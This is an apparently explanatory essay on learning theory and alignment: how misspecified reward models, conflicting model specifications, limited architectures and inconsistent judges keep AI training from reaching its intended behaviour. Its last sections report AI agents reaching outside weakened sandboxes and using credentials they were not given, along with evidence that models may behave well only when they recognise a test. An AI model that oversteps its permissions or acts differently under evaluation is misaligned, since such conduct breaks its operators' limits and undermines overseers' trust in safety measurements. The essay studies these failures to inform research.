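The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the model can't express. A constraint keeps them from accounting for anything that would change the direction in which the two-stage method first moves the model. In the example, the first and second answers must share the same adjustment. Raising both by 1.5 accounts for the third answer's low reward, and θ can then reflect that the second answer is better than the first. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives the second answer a probability of 51%, however the comparisons are distributed. It falls short of the two-stage method here because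 the proof that they agree covers only large values of β, which keep the model close to its starting point.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the repair, AuxDPO, on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. Before training, the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 25% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Training on a general set of preferences raised this to 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. Training on questions from the same test raised it to 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. On history questions, DPO with the general preferences lowered accuracy from 38% to 33%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47%.

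These are good results for AuxDPO as a training method, although they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification. Each test question also has one correct answer, so we can learn little from the experiments about raters who disagree. AuxDPO still assumes that some reward explains all the comparisons, which is impossible when the preferences form a cycle.

### Contradictions in written specifications

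A developer can avoid a vote by writing down how the assistant should behave and having people or AI models judge answers against the document. Whoever writes the document then decides the target, at least if the document gives a consistent result for every input. If two of its rules conflict on some input, no answer to that input can follow both, so no hypothesis class, however large, contains a hypothesis that always complies.

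Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For 150,000 random pairs of values, language models wrote requests in which an assistant has to trade one value against the other, plus variants in which the user clearly favors one side. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and an AI model scored how strongly each answer favored or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models in more than 70,000 scenarios, out of a set of about 300,000.

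The next step was to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Three AI judges decided by majority vote, and an answer they found ambiguous counted as a failure. Each row below covers 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
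| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in very different ways and all fail, the specification may have left no way to comply. Some scenarios that Zhang and colleagues examined fit this explanation. In one, a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could do harm. A model breaks the safety rules if it answers and the rule to assume the best intentions if it refuses. In another, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the emphasis on accuracy but conflicts with a rule to present views from anywhere on the opinion spectrum.

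The percentages do not measure how often specifications contradict themselves in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to create conflicts. A failure by all five models is only indirect evidence of a contradiction, since the models may share a weakness or the judges may have misread the rules. The examples are more convincing because a reader can check each one against the text.

The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions made it inaccurate and therefore a violation.

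These judges were AI models, so the figures don't measure how often human raters agree. If every case were equally contested, agreement of about 72% would correspond to a split of roughly 83 to 17, and the noise bound would be only about four times ln N true errors. But some cases are nearly unanimous while others are close to even, and the bound depends on the most contested input. Zhang and colleagues also found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. Such differences don't average out when a single judge does all the marking, so the assistant would learn that judge's reading.

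Even a single judge may read the same rule inconsistently. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had AI models judge the same answer against one rule and then against a longer list containing that rule. In one example, an assistant encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole Model Spec. The inconsistency almost always ran in this direction, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. A developer who trains on such verdicts would get a different target by changing the length of the list. Clearer rules and further training of the judge both made the verdicts more consistent.

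### Targets that allow several answers

Most of these difficulties come from assuming that each input has exactly one right answer. If either answer is acceptable when raters split 70 to 30, the assistant makes no mistake whichever it gives. The preference cycle is harmless too if A, B and C are all good enough.

Allowing several answers can also make a misspecified problem realizable without changing the hypothesis class. For the target "yes only on 4 and 5", the threshold c = 4 errs on 6, 7 and 8. If the developer accepts either answer on those three inputs, c = 4 makes no mistakes, and halving would reach a last mistake as long as it received corrections only on the other five. Accepting either answer on 8 alone would not be enough, because every threshold still errs on at least one of 4, 5, 6 and 7.

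*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies hypotheses that give a set of acceptable answers for each input. In the paper, a problem is realizable if some hypothesis gives exactly the right set every time. The assistant could answer well under a weaker condition, that some hypothesis reliably gives one acceptable answer per input. Whether this weaker condition is enough for learning depends on the feedback.

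Suppose the same question comes up in every round and has 100 possible answers. Either answer 1 is acceptable in every round or answer 2 is, and the learner doesn't know which. In each round, one of the other 98 answers, drawn at random, is also acceptable, and the learner sees that one as a demonstration. One of two rules, always giving answer 1 or always giving answer 2, therefore makes no mistakes. But the demonstrations don't help the learner tell which, so if it sees nothing else, it errs in at least about half the rounds on average. If it were also told whether its own answer was acceptable, it could find the right rule by trying answer 1 once.

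When no hypothesis gives the right sets, the best achievable regret depends on what the learner sees after each round:

| Feedback | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | can grow linearly, even with three hypotheses |
| One acceptable answer, and whether the learner's own was acceptable | at most of order √(d × n × T log T), with n possible answers |
| All acceptable answers | at most of order √(dT log T), and constant for some classes |

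Here d is a version of the Littlestone dimension suited to each kind of feedback. In the first row, the three hypotheses have a dimension of 1, so the learner would make at most one mistake if one of them were right. As in language generation, a finite mistake bound does not ensure sublinear regret here. Fine-tuning data for language models often contain one demonstrated answer per prompt, which is the kind of feedback in the first row. Feedback from users may add the information in the second row, but for whole texts n is so large that the bound is of little use. Regret can stay constant in the third row partly because Pour and colleagues judge the hypotheses strictly, counting one as wrong whenever its set is not exactly right, even if most of the answers in it are acceptable.

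A target can also be too permissive, since a learner can easily stop making mistakes when nearly every answer counts as correct. In the stress test, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defense. All five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, and all five passed. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. Zhang and colleagues think the first kind of answer is better, but the specification did not distinguish between them.

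### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's latest revision of the Model Spec gives its models more room for judgment. The document now rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

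The revision handles some kinds of disagreement by making the right answer depend on who is asking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the chain of command, which determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. If one user likes blunt criticism and another prefers gentle criticism, the assistant can satisfy both, much as it could in the preference cycle once it knew each user's group.

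A chain of command settles conflicts between people with different authority, but it doesn't rank two values that the same document asks for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict and criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so that they give little guidance on hard cases. The quoted passages describe one such conflict. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. If a user asks the model to send an angry email they may regret, this allows many different replies but rules out silently refusing to send it.

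Such a specification makes the target realizable only if its rules leave at least one acceptable answer on every input that occurs and training can reach a hypothesis that always chooses an acceptable answer. Leaving room for judgment makes both conditions easier to meet if the developer accepts any answer a reasonable judge could defend. If the developer accepts only what a particular judge thinks best, each input again has one right answer, and if that judge is a different person each time, the 70–30 split returns.

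Both conditions also refer to one fixed version of the document. OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, and acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current text. The October revision let users override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, so an action that was a mistake under the old version may be acceptable under the new one. If a later revision stopped users from overriding a rule, a model that had already stopped making mistakes could start making them again.

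## A trained language model: is the intended behavior in the class?

Even when a specification leaves an acceptable answer on every input, training may not be able to produce a model that always gives one. With halving, the class was a list that someone had written down, so anyone who knew the target could check whether it was there. A language model comes with no such list. Its developer chooses an architecture, meaning the layout of the network and the number of its parameters, and a training procedure then sets the parameters. "The class" could refer to any of three sets:

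- Expressible rules are those that some setting of the parameters would produce.
- Reachable rules are those that the training procedure can arrive at with the data and computing power available.
- Fitting rules are those that agree with every correction so far.

Training can reach only rules that the model can express, and it may be unable to reach many of those. Suppose the inputs are again 1 to 8, the target is "yes only on 4 and 5", and the model can express all 37 intervals. If its training procedure adjusts only the lower end and leaves the upper end at 8, it can reach only the eight thresholds. After corrections on inputs 1 to 5, four expressible intervals fit, those that start at 4 and end at 5, 6, 7 or 8. The target is one of them, but training can reach only "yes from 4 upward". That rule is right on inputs 1 to 5 but wrong on input 6, and after that correction no reachable rule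 fits.

Large networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce a loss. Unlike halving, gradient descent does not compare all the rules the network can express, so it may never find a perfect rule even if one exists. A plan that relies on a last correction therefore works only if training can reach the target, which is harder to establish than whether the network can express it.

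### Two words of context

Some older language models could not express very simple targets. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind" respectively.

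Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give them the same prediction. If it predicts "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it errs with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He". When the two prompts are equally common, its average error rate is 1/2 for any q. As in the game with two constant predictions, corrections can only raise or lower q.

A model that used the previous eight words could tell the prompts apart, so it could express the right rule. But models of this type learn by counting which word follows each context. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 4 × 10^37 contexts of eight words, and no collection of text is large enough to supply all the counts. Transformers don't need a separate count for each context, because they can apply what they learn from one sentence to similar ones, and they handle such pronouns easily.

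### Counting letters

With a large network, it is harder to tell why a model fails. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, sometimes answering 6 or 7.

Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. Such networks can still count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word one letter at a time and counts reliably. R1 uses the same base network as V3, so it did not need more parameters to do this. It had further training and could use intermediate text.

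Kalai and colleagues distinguish a model family that cannot represent the target from one that can but has produced a badly fitted model. V3's wrong answers alone were compatible with either explanation. R1's success shows that we can't say what a network can express without specifying how much it may write before answering, but it doesn't settle whether V3 could have learned to count without intermediate steps.

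### Why a good model of text still makes errors

Kalai and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to every architecture. Divide all plausible outputs into V valid ones and E errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now give the model a different task, in which it has to tell valid outputs from errors. Half of the test examples come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. The model can do this by accepting an output whenever it gives that output a probability above 1/E. Then

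error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to the accepted outputs.

The proof adds up the two kinds of classification mistake:

- Some errors get accepted. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so the accepted share of all errors is at most the chance that the model generates one of them.
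- Some valid examples get rejected. Their share of the source's output equals, to within δ, the chance that the model generates something it would reject. Such an output is either an error or a valid output with a probability of at most 1/E, and the valid ones add up to at most V/E.

Each kind of example makes up half of the test, so these two shares add up to twice the classification error rate. Every error the model can generate is either accepted or rejected, which gives the bound.

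Training on text tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the accepted outputs too much or too little total probability could lower its log-loss by rescaling their probabilities. The bound then implies a minimum error rate when the architecture is misspecified. If the architecture's best classifier is wrong on 10% of the test, and V/E and δ are negligible, every model with that architecture generates errors at least 20% of the time.

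Missing information has the same effect even if the architecture can express anything. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training data. A large network could store the other dates too, but the data do not determine what they are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only on text to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They build on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance that the next observation is new roughly equals the share of observations that have occurred only once. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the exact bound is about 19%, minus δ.

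A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and declines everything else. Such a model is easy to build, but training on text would not produce it, because it imitates the text poorly. Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so training for high scores on them rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and scoring a right answer as plus one point and a wrong answer as minus nine. The model can express the rule "decline when unsure" under either scoring system, but the scoring affects whether it learns that rule in training.

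### How much of the loss comes from finite size

Scaling laws estimate how a language model's log-loss depends on its size and its training data. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a widely used formula in 2022, and Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI corrected the fit in 2024. For a model with P parameters trained on n tokens, the corrected average loss per token is about

1.82 + 482/P^0.348 + 2,085/n^0.366.

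The term with P estimates approximation error, since it remains however much text the model sees. The term with n comes from limited data. The constant 1.82 is the irreducible loss. Most of it presumably arises because a writer could have continued in several ways, but the fit cannot separate this from errors that transformers would make at any size.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three parts are:

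| Source of loss | Loss per token | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.82 | 92% |
| Finite size | 0.081 | 4% |
| Finite data | 0.075 | 4% |

A loss of 0.081 means that finite size lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%, as a geometric average. With a trillion parameters, this part of the loss would fall to about 0.032, but that is an extrapolation because the researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models. The approximation error does not reach zero at any finite size, but it is already a small part of the total loss.

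This is an approximation error for predicting text, which is a different target from the intended behavior. A model with no approximation error would reproduce the training text's mistakes as often as people make them. The average loss can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one token in 100,000 decides whether an agent deletes a file it should keep, and the model gives the right token a probability of 50% instead of nearly 100%. That adds about 0.000007 to the average loss, less than a ten-thousandth of the loss due to finite size. No one could detect such a failure from the loss curve. Log-loss can even be lower for the model that gives more wrong answers, as the two-model example in the imitation section showed.

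### Reasons to expect a match

Mathematical results partly support the view that large networks can express almost any behavior a developer might want. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough. Researchers later proved similar theorems for transformers. But these theorems allow the network to be as large as the target requires. They don't guarantee that a network of a given size is large enough, or that training will find the right parameters.

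A 2017 experiment bears on whether training can find them. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and others gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of a standard data set and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks learned to reproduce essentially all the labels, though they could do no better than guess on new images. So gradient descent can find even a rule with no pattern, as long as the rule only has to hold on a finite list of inputs.

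Reasoning steps extend what a model of fixed size can do. A transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so without intermediate steps it cannot solve some problems that need many steps in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under idealized assumptions, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the amount of intermediate text may grow polynomially with the length of the input. Tools can supply missing information, so a model that can search records does not need to have memorized every birthday.

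The developer can also make the target easier by accepting several answers or allowing the model to decline, and the model needs to be right only on inputs that occur. These points are good reasons to think that a model can express many useful behaviors. There is much weaker evidence that training can produce those behaviors on every input.

### Reasons to doubt it

A fixed network can express only finitely many rules. One with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(1.12 trillion) settings. If a target consists of two trillion unrelated yes/no facts, there are 2^(2 trillion) possible targets, so nearly all of them are outside the class. Behaving well can depend on many facts, though few people would describe it as a list of two trillion unrelated ones. For example, an assistant that must never recommend a harmful combination of drugs has to know which combinations are harmful or be able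 to look them up.

For learners that model the world in general, Vanessa Kosoy considers it extremely implausible that any hypothesis class could be practical to specify, feasible to learn and rich enough to contain an exact description of the universe. One reason is that the universe is far more computationally complex than any learner inside it.

One published objection is that how hard a class is to learn should not depend on how hard its individual hypotheses are to compute. A class could contain just two functions of a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them), both hard to compute. One could give the fewest colors needed so that no two points joined by a line share a color, and the other the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other. For a pentagon, these are 3 and 2, so one labeled pentagon identifies the target. The learner has then finished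 learning, although it may still be unable to compute the answer for a large graph.

Kosoy accepted the point but considered it mostly unimportant. She replied that, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Developers need learning because they do not know much of what the system should know, and the rest would take too much work to write down. The class therefore has to be very broad, and nobody can narrow it to two candidates in advance. This is an unproven judgment about realistic classes, but the history of machine learning gives little reason to expect an exception.

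Kosoy's conclusion applies less directly to behavior than to world models. A thermostat that must turn on the heating below 20 degrees can do so perfectly without any model of the weather. The rule "Never use a password you were not given" is similar, at least when it is clear what the agent was given. But under the rule "Never cause more harm than good", the right action depends on consequences throughout the world. Kosoy's argument against realizability is therefore stronger the closer a specification comes to judging actions by all their effects.

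An error in one part of a model can also spoil another part that it could have got right. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy tells Filan about a learner that predicts a sequence of bits. It has a correct hypothesis about the even positions but none about the odd ones, and as a result it may fail to learn either. Suppose that 60% of even bits are ones, in random order, while the odd bits alternate between 0 and 1. Hypothesis A gives the even bits the right odds but gives each odd bit only a 10% chance of being a one. Hypothesis B gives each even bit a 40% chance of being a one and each odd bit a 50% chance. A's overconfidence about the odd bits adds more log-loss than B's error about the even bits. After 20 bits of each kind, a typical sequence is about 5,400 times as probable under B as under A, so the learner adopts the wrong odds for the even bits.

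In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why this problem arises for any agent that is part of the world it models. The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a fully detailed model of the world, and a complete model would also have to include the agent. The agent's beliefs can also change what they describe. For example, no map of a planned road can be right if the construction crew looks at the map and deliberately builds a different road. The same may happen to a language model whose forecasts people read and react to.

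Bayesian learning has a regret guarantee even without realizability. If a hypothesis has starting weight w, the learner's total log-loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), or about 14 for a weight of one in a million. Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's beliefs may still oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be wrong. They also discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but the known guarantees for its actions all assume realizability. Low prediction loss therefore does not establish that an agent acts well.

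Demski and Garrabrant add a qualification that weakens the argument from size. An agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able only to approximate their consequences. In that sense, it would contain the right model. But mistake bounds count wrong outputs, so the agent still makes a mistake whenever its approximation gives the wrong answer.

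### What a consistent record can establish

Consistent corrections cannot show a developer that the intended behavior belongs to the class that training searches. As long as no input has received two incompatible labels, some class contains a rule that fits the entire record, such as a table that lists every corrected answer and gives "no" for every other input. That class may not be the one that training searches.

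A fit is weaker evidence of a pattern when the class is larger. N rules can produce at most N of the 2^m possible labelings of m inputs, so if the labels were fair coin tosses, the chance that some rule fits would be at most N/2^m. For the eight thresholds and all eight inputs, this bound is about 3%, so a fit would be fairly strong evidence of a pattern. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, N can be as large as 2^(16 billion). By this calculation, a fit to fewer than 16 billion labels is no evidence of a pattern, and the experiment with random labels confirms that networks can fit labels that have no pattern.

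Success on new inputs is better evidence. Networks trained on real labels usually do well on new inputs that resemble their training data, so training must favor some of the rules that fit that data over others. But this supports only the claim that the error rate will be low on similar inputs, not that the network will eventually stop making mistakes.

A record of failures is also hard to interpret. For linear classifiers, a few examples can prove that no line fits. Nobody has a practical proof of this kind for large language models. Errors that remain after training might disappear with a longer run, a different starting point or better data.

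### Reading the remaining failures in a sandbox test

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models stay within these limits when the sandbox has a flaw. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last two figures are too close to rank those models, because chance could easily produce such a difference over a couple of thousand scenarios.

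The remaining 3.1% could be approximation error, which no amount of training on this architecture would remove, or a sign that learning is unfinished. Results from two models are too few to tell which. If every further improvement cuts the rate by the same factor as the step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the next two will bring it to about 0.25% and 0.02%. But if 3% is the lowest rate the class allows, the avoidable part has already fallen from 36 percentage points to 0.1, and further training could lower the rate by only that last 0.1 points. The models may also differ in size, data and training method, in which case their rates don't belong on the same learning curve.

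Controlled experiments would be more informative:

| Experiment, with everything else unchanged | Expected if learning is unfinished | Expected with approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Add many more varied corrections | The failure rate on new scenarios keeps falling | The rate levels off above zero |
| Use a larger network or allow more reasoning | Little change | The rate falls |
| Train on the failed scenarios together with the rest | The model gets all of them right | Fixing some scenarios breaks others |

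None of these results would be conclusive by itself. The rate can also level off because gradient descent is stuck or because the latest corrections contain nothing new, and a larger network may learn faster from the same data. If fixing some scenarios breaks others, the target may be contradictory. But if the rate stops falling with more data and better optimization, and then falls when only the network grows, approximation error is the most likely explanation.

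Running each scenario several times would help too. In 1,700 scenarios, a failure rate of 3.1% means about 53 failures. If the model is equally likely to fail in every scenario, a second run should repeat only one or two of those failures. If nearly all 53 recur, the model is consistently wrong about some kind of situation, and researchers can study what those scenarios have in common.

Anthropic later published a more detailed test called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports misuse rates over more than 1,700 scenarios of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the latest models. These rates are lower than those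 Pogorelec reported, but the scenarios or definitions of failure may differ, so combining the two sets of figures into one trend would be a mistake.

Siren's failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the lowest rates count only the use of outside resources without reasonable authorization. The latest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. If the intended rule is "never try to leave", these models are much further from the target than a rate of about 1% suggests.

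The same test provides some evidence about what the models can express. Researchers added instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, and brought them down to about 2% or less for the latest models. The parameters did not change, so the networks could already produce the intended behavior in most of these scenarios when the input included the rule. A limit on what they can express therefore does not explain most of the earlier attempts, though it might explain the remaining 2%. Stating the rule also changes the problem, much as adding a feature does for a linear classifier, and it works only for boundaries that the developer thought to describe.

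Anthropic then combined these instructions with a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check on each command. Misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Because the check is separate from the model, this result measures the whole system more than the model's own rule. Even with zero failures in 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 0.18% at 95% confidence, or 1,800 failures in a million similar tasks. 杨 also reports that Anthropic has not fully determined why the newer models do better. Training examples and practice environments that enforce boundaries may have contributed.

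The rule "stay inside the sandbox whenever the situation looks like a test" would also fit a good test record. If all corrections come from tests, they cannot distinguish this rule from the intended one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts from a separate behavioral audit, Anthropic's judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. These numbers don't show that awareness improved the models' behavior, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. To estimate it, researchers could suppress the internal signs of test awareness and run the same sandbox scenarios again. If misuse rose, part of the apparent progress since Mythos 5 would come from a rule that fits the tests and fails in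 real use.
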